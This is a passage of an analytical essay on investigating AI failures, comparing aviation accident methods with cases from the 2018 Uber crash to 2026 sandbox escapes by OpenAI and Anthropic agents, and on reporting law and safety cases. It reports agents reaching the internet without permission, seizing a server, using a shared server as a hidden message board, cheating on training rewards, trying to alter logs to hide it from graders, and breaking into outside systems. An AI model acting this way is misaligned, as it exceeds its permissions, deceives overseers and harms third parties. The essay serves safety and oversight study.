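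## What investigations have found and what evidence must be kept

Investigators have had to explain several serious failures of machine learning systems, from a fatal car crash in 2018 to break-ins by AI agents in 2026. The cases differ in which records existed, how far back investigators could trace the cause, and whether it was a single fault.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's automated driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, which investigates road accidents as well as air accidents, had unusually good evidence. Uber supplied the sensor data, the system's classifications and predicted paths, the car's planned and actual movements, and video of the road and the safety operator in the driver's seat. Investigators compared the recorded movements with data from the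 car's Volvo control modules, and the two agreed.

The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, then kept changing its classification of her:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between standing still and along the next lane |
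| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's lane |

Two design decisions made these changes dangerous. Whenever the classification changed, the system ignored the object's earlier movement, so it repeatedly treated Herzberg as a new object. It also made no allowance for jaywalkers. The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but did not brake during a one-second delay that Uber had built in because of concerns about false alarms. It then only sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown, because it could not avoid the collision within its braking limits.

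By a rough calculation from the published figures, the car still had just enough time to stop when, 2.5 seconds before impact, the system predicted that a bicycle would carry on along the next lane. Uber limited braking to 7 metres per second squared, and the braking could build up by only 5 metres per second squared each second, so full braking took 1.4 seconds to reach. In that time a car doing 45 mph travels about 26 metres and slows to about 15 metres per second. Stopping from there takes another 15² / (2 × 7) ≈ 16 metres. At its original speed, the car covers those 42 metres in 2.1 seconds, so it had to start braking at least that long before impact.

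Uber changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when the object's classification changes. It could make this repair without knowing why the classification had switched between a vehicle and an unknown object. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told the NTSB that the new software would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact.

The NTSB also traced the crash to causes outside the software. It named as the probable cause the distraction of the operator, who had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving. It found that Uber had made her distraction more dangerous by switching off Volvo's automatic braking whenever its own system was driving and by cutting the crew from two operators to one. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed perfect sensors, the automatic braking avoided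 the collision in 17 of 20 variations. Uber could have checked its recordings for distracted operators but rarely did. Fortune reported that Uber's self-driving unit had no standalone safety division and no formal safety plan.

No sensor or system had reported a failure. The investigation identified several conditions, and changing any one of them might have saved Herzberg's life.

### Two failures from 2025

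In April 2025, an OpenAI update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter its users and endorse their anger and impulsive plans. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. In May it published an account of the changes it had made to the model, which included using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users as a training reward, adding fresher data and making better use of memory. Each change had looked helpful on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have caused the flattery, partly because the new reward weakened the one that had limited it. The model had done well on the standard tests, though some expert testers had said that it felt slightly off.

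The evidence here was a list of changes, some test results and a few people's impressions. To confirm which combination of changes was responsible, OpenAI would have to train a separate version for every possible combination. Three changes give 2³ = 8 versions, including the old model and the new one, and ten changes give 1,024. Even a partial test requires a separate record of each change, so that engineers can rebuild the model without one of them.

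Later that year, users complained that Anthropic's Claude models had got worse, and some suspected the company of weakening them deliberately. In September 2025 Anthropic published a post-mortem that blamed three infrastructure bugs. One sent some requests to servers configured for much longer documents. Another, a misconfiguration, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third involved a fault in a compiler, the program that translates code for a particular chip, and sometimes made the system discard the most likely next word.

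This was the only one of these cases in which investigators found specific faults in ordinary software and a fix for each, which is roughly the outcome an aircraft engineer would hope for. The investigation still took weeks because the bugs overlapped and produced different symptoms on different hardware. Investigators needed to know which server, chip and compiler had handled each request. A log of model versions would not have helped, since the weights hadn't changed.

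### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two models in a sandbox, an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. The models worked as agents that could run commands and use other software. Some agents got online, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems while looking for answers to the test.

Hugging Face and OpenAI each had part of the evidence about the break-in at Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but did not know which model had caused them. OpenAI had records of its agents but did not connect them to the break-in until 20 July, the day after an alert about unusual activity on its own systems. The two companies then found that the same stolen credentials, outside account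 and OpenAI server name appeared in both investigations.

OpenAI's technical report also describes several earlier signals:

- **Late May:** an internal team saw an agent using a shared software server as a message board, and saw agents reach the internet without permission.
- **27 June:** responders traced a security alert to the hacking test. The on-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop it.
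- **5 July:** after an outage, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of the server. They preserved its storage and had it rebuilt, and testing resumed on 7 July.
- **8 July:** agents were online again.

According to OpenAI, the people in charge of incident response did not realise at the time how significant the agents' messages to each other were.

The company then looked for causes in training by reviewing millions of past runs, including the models' written reasoning. It found that training had sometimes rewarded cheating. In one case, an agent that was supposed to recreate a program obtained the original, copied it and earned a reward. Cheating became more common over the training runs that led to the incident, and in one of them, so did probing of the surrounding infrastructure.

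The test was part of the problem. No model had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as any other task.

The evidence for this explanation gets weaker the further back it traces the failure. The logs show what the agents did, but the link to training rewards is a correlation over time, and confirming it would take another training run without those rewards. The Decoder reports that for this kind of work, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, wants investigators to be able to search training data for similar incidents and recommends experiments that remove parts of the data.

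In OpenAI's own timeline, impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents had already occurred together by May. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's explanation that a "rare and unexpected confluence" of the three caused the incident.

OpenAI also let outsiders examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days spent at the company's premises investigating events between 26 June and 13 July. That period begins a month after the first signals, so it leaves out much of what an accident investigator would want to examine.

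### Anthropic revises its explanation

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs that found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. The models were doing "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which they had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins, so Anthropic's transcripts may have been the only evidence of them.

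In its first account, on 30 July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. It relied heavily on the models' written reasoning, in which the models often described the real internet as part of a simulation. In September Anthropic withdrew much of that explanation and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said.

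Experiments on the saved transcripts had changed an earlier conclusion. The most worrying incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. Researchers showed fresh copies of the model each result that the original had received, one at a time and without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system, while the original had clearly made that judgment in its reasoning for only about 1%.

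The researchers also edited the transcript at several points and reran the model from each one. Just before the model committed to publishing the package, they added hints that the internet was real. The share of runs in which its reasoning acknowledged this possibility rose from about 11% to 88%. However, the model still acted outside the test environment in about 45% of runs, the same as without the hints. When they added an unambiguous statement that the target was on the public internet, the model stopped pursuing that route in every run, though in 22% of them it looked for a simulated way to publish the package instead.

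A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped the model 90% of the time when given immediately before the next action, but only 40% of the time when given three turns earlier. This suggests that the model's recent actions led it to continue, regardless of the evidence about its surroundings.

These experiments are about as close as anyone has come to a proper accident reconstruction for a language model. They needed the full transcript, the same model and a way to imitate the tools it had used. Anthropic acknowledges that they also have a weakness, because an edited transcript still contains the model's earlier misbehaviour and the model may simply continue it.

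Anthropic found no single root cause in training. Some training runs contained the same biased reasoning, but it did not become more common as training went on. The open connection was necessary for these incidents, and Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented them, but the connection doesn't fully explain the behaviour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 was deliberately given internet access and still took unauthorised actions.

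In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, Anthropic discovered a set that its first search for incidents had missed. The set contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

### Investigators who are not regulators

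After an air accident, investigators look for two recorders that are built to survive a crash. One keeps at least the last 25 hours of flight data, such as height, speed and the positions of the controls. The other records sound in the cockpit. Both run all the time, so nobody has to predict which flight will need investigating.

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), governs aircraft accident investigations. It makes prevention the sole objective of an investigation and rules out assigning blame or liability. It requires investigators to be independent of the aviation regulator, and it lets the countries where the aircraft was designed, built and registered take part. It restricts the use of sensitive records such as cockpit recordings, so that pilots and companies have less reason to withhold them.

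The Tempe report illustrates why independence matters. The NTSB can only make recommendations, not fine companies or change rules, which left it free to criticise the regulators. It listed Arizona's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing as a contributing factor, and called the federal road safety agency's process for reviewing companies' safety self-assessments inadequate. An agency investigating its own area of responsibility would have found it harder to reach those conclusions.

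Under this arrangement, courts handle blame separately from the safety investigation. The Tempe operator, for example, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. US law keeps the NTSB's reports out of lawsuits for damages, so a company can help investigators without having their report used against it in those lawsuits.

Aviation also separates early facts from later conclusions. A preliminary report, due within about 30 days, mostly records what happened. The final report explains the causes, often a year or more later. Anthropic's July account might have held up better if it had been split this way. Its facts about the misconfiguration and the affected organisations were useful immediately, but its explanation of the models' behaviour needed another six weeks of work.

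According to the AI Incident Database, a public archive of harm involving AI, aviation owes much of its safety to analysing and archiving past accidents, though AI differs from aviation in important respects. The effect of investigations, like that of documentation, is hard to separate from everything else aviation does well. But it is plausible that studying past incidents improves safety, and Anthropic's search is a small example, because one company's disclosure led another to find incidents that had gone unnoticed for months.

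### A recorder for a trained model

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) divides the possible causes of an incident into three groups: how developers trained and designed the system, the inputs and surroundings that set off the incident, and errors in how the agent observed, understood, decided or acted. It then matches them to the evidence needed to test them, mainly activity logs, documentation of and access to the system, and information about the agent's tools. The five cases suggest a more specific list:

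| What to keep | What it includes | Where it mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Images or sensor readings; for an agent, instructions, documents and the results of its commands | Anthropic edited saved inputs to test explanations |
| Outputs | Classifications, positions or text, including written reasoning | Uber's data contained each change of classification |
| Model version | A fingerprint of the weights that changes if any weight does | The models in Anthropic's incidents behaved differently |
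| Configuration | Settings, safeguards, serving software and hardware | The 2025 bugs left Claude's weights unchanged |
| Tool actions | Every command and network connection, with the time | OpenAI and Hugging Face could match their records |
| The model itself | The final weights and copies saved during training | Anthropic could re-run its models |
| Human actions | What operators and on-call staff saw and decided | Distraction in Tempe; the decision of 27 June at OpenAI |

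Investigators can reproduce the runway detector's wrong answer with just the image and the model version. A chatbot may answer differently when run again, but investigators can feed the saved text back through the same weights, one token at a time, and the network will repeat the original calculations apart from tiny rounding differences.

Keeping the weights also saves a lot of storage, because anyone who has them can recalculate the model's internal values from the text of a run. Suppose a language model has 100 layers and each passes on 10,000 numbers per token, at two bytes each. Recording all of them would take 2 megabytes per token, or 2 terabytes for a run of a million tokens. The text of that run takes up about 4 megabytes. If the developer deletes the model, most of these experiments become impossible, even though the text remains.

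Unlike an aircraft, a computer agent can sometimes tamper with the record of its own actions. OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to erase or change their outputs or message logs to hide cheating from automated graders. None of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors received. But on 19 July, agents also obtained credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. An agent's recorder should therefore run on a separate system that the agent can't write to or delete from.

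Even an intact log can mislead investigators. One of Anthropic's newer monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. Investigators therefore need an independent record of what the model did as well as a record of what it wrote. Volvo's modules provided that independent record in Tempe, and Hugging Face's logs did in July 2026.

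### What the law requires so far

Several sets of rules cover part of this list, but most are not yet in force or apply only to extreme events.

| Rule | What it asks for | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EASA's concept paper | A way to record the data needed to explain the system's behaviour afterwards | Guidance |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Automatic logs, normally kept for at least six months; reports of serious incidents, usually within 15 days | Postponed to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others |
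| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | Reports of serious incidents without undue delay | In force |
| California's SB 53 | Reports of critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Reports within 72 hours | From the start of 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Reports within 72 hours and a yearly independent audit | From the start of 2027 |

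EASA covers explanations after a flight in the same section as explanations for developers. Its recording objective covers both routine safety monitoring and accident investigation. That would suit the runway detector well, but by its own description, the 2024 paper is not yet definitive or detailed guidance. The AI Act's logging rules don't apply either, because the Act leaves aircraft to aviation law.

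The AI Act's six-month minimum also looks short given the 2026 cases. Anthropic found its January incident in August. If it had kept its transcripts for exactly six months, it would have deleted the evidence before anyone knew to look for it.

The American state laws set a much higher threshold than aviation does. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* reports that California's law targets catastrophic risk, defined as serious injury to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage. The reporting duty also covers some smaller events, such as a loss of control over a model that injures someone. But according to Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, no breakout so far has clearly qualified, and New York and Illinois use essentially the same definition. In aviation, the JetBlue pitch-down led to checks on thousands of aircraft even though it caused only minor injuries.

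European law is less clear. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the EU's AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an inquiry. Fischer and Presta doubt that the law required a report, because nobody was hurt and the attack didn't seriously damage property or disrupt critical infrastructure. The European Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance isn't binding. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns against concluding from OpenAI's disclosure that the European rules work much better than the American ones.

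LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, points out that the three state laws don't specify what investigation must follow a report or what evidence the developer must keep. A company could report an incident within 72 hours and delete the transcripts the next day without breaking the reporting rule, though a pending lawsuit might require it to keep them.

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, published in September 2026, makes seven recommendations that address most of these gaps. Each has a fairly direct counterpart in that year's events:

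| Recommendation | Counterpart in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | Agents took over an OpenAI server days before the Hugging Face breach |
| Cover training, testing and internal use | The OpenAI and Anthropic breaches described above all happened during tests |
| Require independent investigation of serious cases | Outsiders had six days at OpenAI |
| Make it easier to identify whose agent did something | Hugging Face didn't know which model had attacked it |
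| Specify which data developers must preserve | Anthropic found one incident more than six months later |
| Pilot legal protection for candid early reports | Companies delayed some disclosures by a month or more |
| Require plans for repairs, check them and share the lessons | Anthropic began its search only after OpenAI's disclosure |

The delays in the sixth row come from Fischer and Presta. After one of OpenAI's agents breached a Medicare statistics portal, the company took a month to tell the Australian government, and then wrote to a general public inbox. It later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting for its internal investigation to finish. Google took nearly two months to tell the public about break-ins by its Gemini model, and did so when a newspaper asked for comment.

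### Near misses

The first recommendation is probably the most valuable and the hardest to write into law. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines a near miss as an event that could have caused real-world harm but didn't. OpenAI's server takeover of early July fits that definition fairly well. It disrupted the company's own systems, and a few days later agents used the same server to access someone else's systems.

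Near misses are useful because they are more common than harmful incidents. If one in 50 sandbox escapes causes harm outside the company, a regulator that hears only about harmful escapes learns of one case instead of 50, and learns of it too late to prevent the harm.

If companies had to report anything suspicious, regulators would receive too many reports. Anthropic's first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts to find four incidents, and most of the rest were presumably harmless. A narrower rule could require a report whenever a model gains access that nobody authorised, whether or not it does damage. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to report the events of early July, while a failed attempt would stay in the company's own log.

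Aviation uses a second channel for less serious events. Pilots and controllers can report mistakes to NASA, which is not their regulator. NASA removes the names, and the FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the person reported them promptly. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* examines nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries and treats the choice between a regulator and a non-regulatory agency as one of the main design decisions. An on-call engineer at an AI company who had doubts about letting a test continue might report them more readily to a non-regulatory agency than to one that can fine the company.

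### Privacy, secrets, storage and liability

Privacy is the best reason not to keep everything. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and legal troubles, and a complete record of those conversations could harm them if it leaked. But privacy protections also make failures harder to investigate. Anthropic wrote in its 2025 post-mortem that its privacy controls had limited engineers' access to the conversations they needed to find the bugs.

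One compromise is to copy cockpit recorders, which overwrite old sound unless an accident happens. A company could delete ordinary conversations after a few weeks but keep the relevant ones when a user, a monitor or another company reports a problem. It would still lose the records of failures that nobody notices for months. The agents in the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents were doing tests, not serving customers, so privacy is a weak reason for deleting those transcripts. A rule could sensibly require companies to keep test and training records for years and customers' conversations for a much shorter time.

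Trade secrets justify restricting access to evidence but not destroying it. Wijk and colleagues worked on OpenAI's premises and stated publicly that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions, apart from what they noted in the text. Anthropic's agreement with METR goes further in some ways. It runs for an initial eight weeks, gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and permits employees to share confidential information. But both arrangements depended on the company's consent, and a company with more to hide could refuse. An accident board with legal powers could see the same material without that consent and still keep the model's design out of its published report.

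Storage costs rarely justify discarding evidence. At one megabyte each, the runway camera's 1,800 images from one approach take up 1.8 gigabytes. An airline with 600 landings a day would collect about 1.1 terabytes daily, or 400 a year. At $20 per terabyte per month, a typical price for cloud storage, keeping a year's images would cost about $8,000 a month. A language model with a trillion weights takes up 2 terabytes at two bytes per weight, so storing 50 copies from different stages of training would cost about $2,000 a month, a tiny fraction of the cost of training the model. Keeping an old model in working order is harder, since it may need software and chips that the company no longer uses.

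Fear of liability may be the main reason evidence stays hidden. A detailed internal report on a break-in could help the victim sue, so lawyers may advise against writing one. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes safe harbours, which protect a company from liability arising from its participation in a reporting scheme. It also suggests that developers in a voluntary scheme pay a deposit and get it back gradually if they take part in good faith. Fischer and Presta write that companies currently bear mostly no responsibility when their agents break out, partly because the main American hacking law requires proof of intent. If so, companies risk less by being open than they may fear, although the law could change.

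If reporting an incident cancelled a company's liability for the damage, the safe harbour would be too broad and would harm the victims. Hugging Face, for example, could lose its claim against OpenAI because OpenAI had reported the incident. Aviation rules protect the report but still allow lawsuits over the accident. A rule for AI could do the same, and could withdraw the protection from any company that deletes the transcripts or the model.

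## Whether the method extends to general-purpose models that keep changing

The runway detector has one job, and its maker can say in advance where and when an airline may use it. The developer of a general-purpose model, such as a large language model, sells it to hospitals, banks and programmers, changes it often, and can't list everything that customers will ask it to do. Several safety engineers argue that developers therefore can't apply aviation's methods to such a model, because those methods start from a defined set of uses.

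### The missing operating domain

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) writes that evaluating the risks of general models without a defined operating domain has become "intractable" because the models have so many possible uses. Khlaaf contrasts this with aviation, where regulators approve a particular design against particular requirements and don't certify a "generic" vehicle.

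Applied to the methods used for the runway detector, the argument has five steps:

1. An error is dangerous only in some surroundings, so engineers need to know the use before they can list the hazards. A wrong runway position can kill people during a landing and does no harm in a video game.
2. Safety requirements come from the hazards, so an incomplete list of hazards means incomplete requirements.
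3. A test set is representative only if it has the same mix of inputs as the use.
4. A failure rate is an average over that mix, so without a mix there is no failure rate.
5. Nobody has defined the use of a general-purpose model.

If all five are true, the developer can't have complete requirements, a representative test set or a meaningful failure rate, however much it tests.

The fourth step is easy to check with invented numbers. Suppose a model answers 10% of questions about drug doses wrongly, and 0.1% of questions about recipes. If one question in 100 is about doses, the model is wrong about 0.2% of the time. If half are about doses, it is wrong about 5% of the time. The overall error rate therefore depends on the mix of questions as well as on the model.

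Khlaaf also objects to treating alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human values, as a substitute for safety. In one of Khlaaf's examples, a self-driving car must move into the correct lane before a turn. That requirement describes what the car is meant to do. A safety requirement adds that the car must not cross a lane boundary if doing so would make other road users brake, accelerate or swerve sharply. Engineers can write the safety requirement only because they know the car will share the road.

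The first four steps apply to any machine. A company can make the fifth step false by using the model for one narrow job.

### Certifying each use

Khlaaf proposes a separate risk assessment for each intended use. Suppose an airline wants a language model to read the notices that airports publish and list closed runways for its crews. (The example and its numbers are invented.) The airline can define an operating domain, such as notices in English from the 140 airports it serves, and ignore the model's errors on unrelated tasks. It can then require the model to miss fewer than one closure in 1,000. By the 3/n rule, a test on 3,000 closures without a miss would support that limit.

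The airline should also limit what the model can do. Ordinary software can discard any output that isn't the name of a runway at the airport in question, and the model doesn't need the ability to send emails or run commands. The agents that broke into Hugging Face also had a defined task, but they could run commands. The runway detector can't leave its operating domain this way because it can only output eight numbers.

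Khlaaf proposes that assessors look for hazards in five categories: the application, the people involved, the places where harm can enter (from sensors to user interfaces), protected characteristics such as age or disability, and the organisation's assets. The assessors then rank each hazard by severity and probability. But Khlaaf leaves estimating these probabilities outside the paper's scope, because a model's design determines how it learns and not what it learns. The airline can estimate them by testing the model on its notices, but a company whose use of a model is less predictable may not be able to.

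A supplier might hope to do most of this work once, for all its customers. Carmakers have a similar idea, the "safety element out of context", which is a part that its maker analyses before knowing which car it will go into. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, report that this is difficult even for an electric motor. One car might have a motor for each wheel, while another has motors only at the back, and analysing every arrangement is more complex than analysing one actual design. A motor has only a few arrangements, but a language model has many possible uses, so the model's supplier would find this much harder.

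New Lines Institute (2026) argues that today's general-purpose models can't meet the standard for safety-critical use, mainly because of problems with reliability, interpretability and the ability to intervene while they run. That is reasonable for a language model that flies an aircraft, but it seems too strong for the notice reader, because ordinary software can check the form of every answer and a dispatcher can compare the list with the original notices. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) points out that partial automation has so far relied on human oversight as a central safeguard, but people are now gradually delegating tasks such as clinical diagnosis to AI. If the airline removes the dispatcher, it loses that safeguard and needs a new assessment.

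Certifying each use does little for a chatbot that anyone can ask anything. It also doesn't cover criminal uses, which no company would submit for approval.

### Safety cases for specified dangers

McDermid and colleagues call safety in a particular use "downstream" and the safety of the model itself "upstream". Upstream safety includes, for example, whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or could evade human control. Developers can name a few dangers that would be unacceptable in any use and write a safety case for each, without needing a complete list of uses.

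Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, worked out such a case for cyberattacks. The authors came from the Centre for the Governance of AI and what is now the UK AI Security Institute. Theirs is an inability argument, which claims that the model can't cause the harm even without safeguards. It goes roughly as follows:

1. The developer claims that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. It divides attacks into known and new kinds, and promises to watch for new ones after release.
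2. Among the known kinds, it picks the easiest ways to do serious harm. In one of these, the model helps a technical non-expert attack critical infrastructure as effectively as a cybersecurity apprentice. If the model can't help with the easiest attacks, it probably can't help with harder ones.
3. It chooses test tasks that resemble the attack, such as capture-the-flag exercises, and finds out how well non-experts and apprentices do on them without the model.
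4. It measures performance with the model and shows that the testers tried hard enough to bring out the model's abilities.

Suppose non-experts solve 4 of 40 exercises by themselves and apprentices solve 14. With the model's help, non-experts solve 9, still fewer than the apprentices, so the claim holds. If someone then connects the model to better tools, non-experts solve 17, more than the apprentices. The weights haven't changed, but the first test underestimated what people could do with them. Goemans and colleagues discuss this problem at length, along with the possibility that a model might deliberately do badly on a test.

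Goemans and colleagues acknowledge other gaps in their template. Testers under commercial pressure may choose tasks that the model is bad at, and governments keep some attack methods secret. If the weights are public, the developer can't withdraw the model after discovering a new danger. The template also has no numerical risk limit, because they don't think anyone can reliably evaluate one for these models yet. They describe uncertainty about completeness, such as whether the developer has found all the relevant risks, as "perhaps the core challenge".

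The template also treats each claim as simply true or false. Suppose the conclusion depends on eight independent claims, and the developer is 95% sure of each. The chance that all eight are true is:

0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66

A reader who sees eight well-supported claims could easily miss that there is a one-in-three chance that at least one is false.

An inability argument also stops working when models improve. The AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments* presented the template as usable for some AI systems of its time. Developers can't use it for models like the ones that broke into Hugging Face in 2026. They have to argue that safeguards would stop the model, or that it would behave well even though it could do harm, and both are harder to show. In *Safety cases at AISI*, the institute judged that nobody could yet write full safety cases for models much more advanced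 than those of the time.

Safety engineers have two main criticisms of this approach. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) object that AI companies have kept the name "safety case" but dropped the specific application and the risk limit. A claim that a model won't cause a "large-scale catastrophe" includes no numerical limit, whereas a protective system at safety integrity level 2, a grade used in industrial safety, may fail at most 1% of the times it has to act. Khlaaf and Myers West also argue that the public, through democratic institutions, should decide how much risk is acceptable, while engineers measure it. Goemans and colleagues largely avoid the second criticism because they assume in their template that somebody else has set the acceptable level.

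Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise the focus on the decision to release a model. They argue that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not because test aircraft don't crash. A full safety case would therefore also cover choices such as changing the training to limit a model's knowledge of chemical and biological weapons. They also fault the template for linking its claim about new kinds of attack to evidence without an argument connecting the two.

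The OpenAI and Anthropic break-ins of 2026 support the criticism about release. They all happened during tests, so a safety case limited to released products would not have covered them.

### Rules for an agent's instructions

Zietsman proposes applying aviation's rules to the instructions that govern an AI agent, since nobody can apply them to its weights. Companies usually give an agent a written document that sets out its task and limits. A person can review this document like any other specification. Zietsman wants it to link each claim to a way of checking it, define what evidence is sufficient, and state when it stops being valid.

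For the notice reader, part of the document might read: "List every closed runway. Each week, a dispatcher compares 50 lists with the original notices and reports any missed closure. These instructions expire if the airline adds an airport or the supplier changes the model."

Zietsman scored 34 real documents on seven principles, each worth up to one point. Thirty-two scored below 3.5 out of 7, and none of the 34 gave a condition under which it would expire. However, Zietsman designed the scoring framework, PromptQ, which the paper promotes, and acknowledges that finding a gap with one's own instrument doesn't validate the instrument. Five AI models did the rating, and there are no data yet on whether agents with low-scoring documents fail more often. The expiry finding is more convincing than the total scores because anyone can check whether a document says when it expires.

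Zietsman concedes that an agent may not follow even a complete document. In Anthropic's experiments, a reminder of which systems were in scope lost much of its effect within three turns.

Listing the assumptions in the document is more promising. Anthropic's instructions wrongly told the models that they had no internet access. If the document had required someone to check this before every run, that person would probably have found the open connection, regardless of how the model responded to its instructions.

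### Why changes are harder to contain

Retraining can change any part of a model's behaviour, and engineers have no links to follow to find what needs retesting. After OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad car maintenance advice, retesting only its answers about cars would have missed its suggestion to rob a bank. Engineers can repeat all the tests for the runway detector, though this takes a lot of work, but a full set of tests for a general-purpose model would have to cover every use.

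The company that relies on a model may not be the one that changes it. Lee and colleagues point out that suppliers can update a model without notice, so the owner of a system built on it can't freeze the version it assessed. A version number helps, but it records only the changes that the supplier counts as a new version. For example, infrastructure bugs made Claude worse in 2025 without changing its weights.

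After a failure, the airline would have its own notices and the model's answers, but not the training data, the saved copies of the weights or the server logs. The supplier may never have had some of these either, if it bought data from a contractor or started from another company's model. *What's Your Context* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2025) examines how to assure closed models, whose developers keep the details secret, inside safety-critical systems. Such uses already include conversational assistants in clinics and software that explains a self-driving car's decisions.

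The airline can deal with part of the problem through a contract that requires the supplier to keep a fixed version available for two years, announce every change to the model or its servers, and preserve records after an incident. Or it could run an open model on its own computers. That would let it freeze the weights and return to an old version, as airlines did with the A320's software, but it still wouldn't have the missing training records.

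Relying on one supplier also creates shared failures. McDermid and colleagues suggest using aviation's analysis of such failures to judge how strong an AI system's safeguards are. If the airline uses a second language model to check the first, and both are built on the same underlying model, one bad update could disable both.

### Two sets of rules for change

Aviation has a standard for tools that engineers rely on during certification, such as programs that test code. This standard, DO-330, sets out when a tool needs to be qualified again. Zietsman describes three cases:

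- If nothing has changed, the qualification still stands.
- If only the tool's surroundings have changed, it stands if the applicant shows that the new surroundings are equivalent and the tool's requirements still apply.
- If the tool itself has changed, the applicant has to requalify it, using an impact analysis to work out which old evidence is still valid.

Even a one-line edit can require new evidence if it affects the results the certification relies on, so the size of a change doesn't determine whether it needs new evidence.

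The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a different arrangement for medical devices that use machine learning. In a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will make and test each one, and their risks. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

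| | DO-330 | FDA change plan |
|---|---|---|
| When the change is assessed | Once the applicant knows exactly what changed | In advance, by type of change |
| What the company has to show | Which old evidence still applies | That the new version passes the agreed tests |
| Main difficulty for a trained model | Every weight may have changed | The tests may not cover a new weakness |
| Best suited to | Occasional changes to ordinary code | Repeated retraining for the same use |

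The FDA's approach suits trained models better because it doesn't depend on a list of internal differences. But it covers only the conditions somebody thought to test.

Suppose a regulator accepted such a plan for the runway detector, which no aviation rule currently provides for. The plan allows the company to retrain the same network on more images from the declared operating domain. On images that the developers haven't seen, the new version may miss no more than 2% overall and 5% in any listed condition. It also may not do worse than the old version by more than 0.5 percentage points in any condition. The company then considers three updates:

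| Update | Test results | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Add 500 images of wet runways in low sun | Misses in those conditions fall from 20% to 4%; misses at noon rise from 0.5% to 0.6% | Permitted |
| Add the same images and train for longer | Misses in those conditions fall to 2%; misses at noon rise to 1.8% | Forbidden, because performance at noon got too much worse |
| Add night images so that the airline can land after dark | Passes every daytime test | Forbidden without a new approval, because night is outside the operating domain |

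With 5,000 noon images, the permitted update raises the number of misses from 25 to 30, which could easily be chance. The longer training raises it to 90, too large an increase to be chance. The night update fails because nobody has analysed the hazards of using the detector at night, and good test results in daylight don't make up for that.

The airline's notice reader fits such a plan less well, because the airline can set limits on the results but doesn't know what the supplier will change. The airline has to treat each new model as a changed tool and repeat the full test.

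Frequent changes also make a fixed test less reliable. Suppose the supplier releases 20 versions in a row that are all slightly too unreliable, and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck. The chance that at least one passes is:
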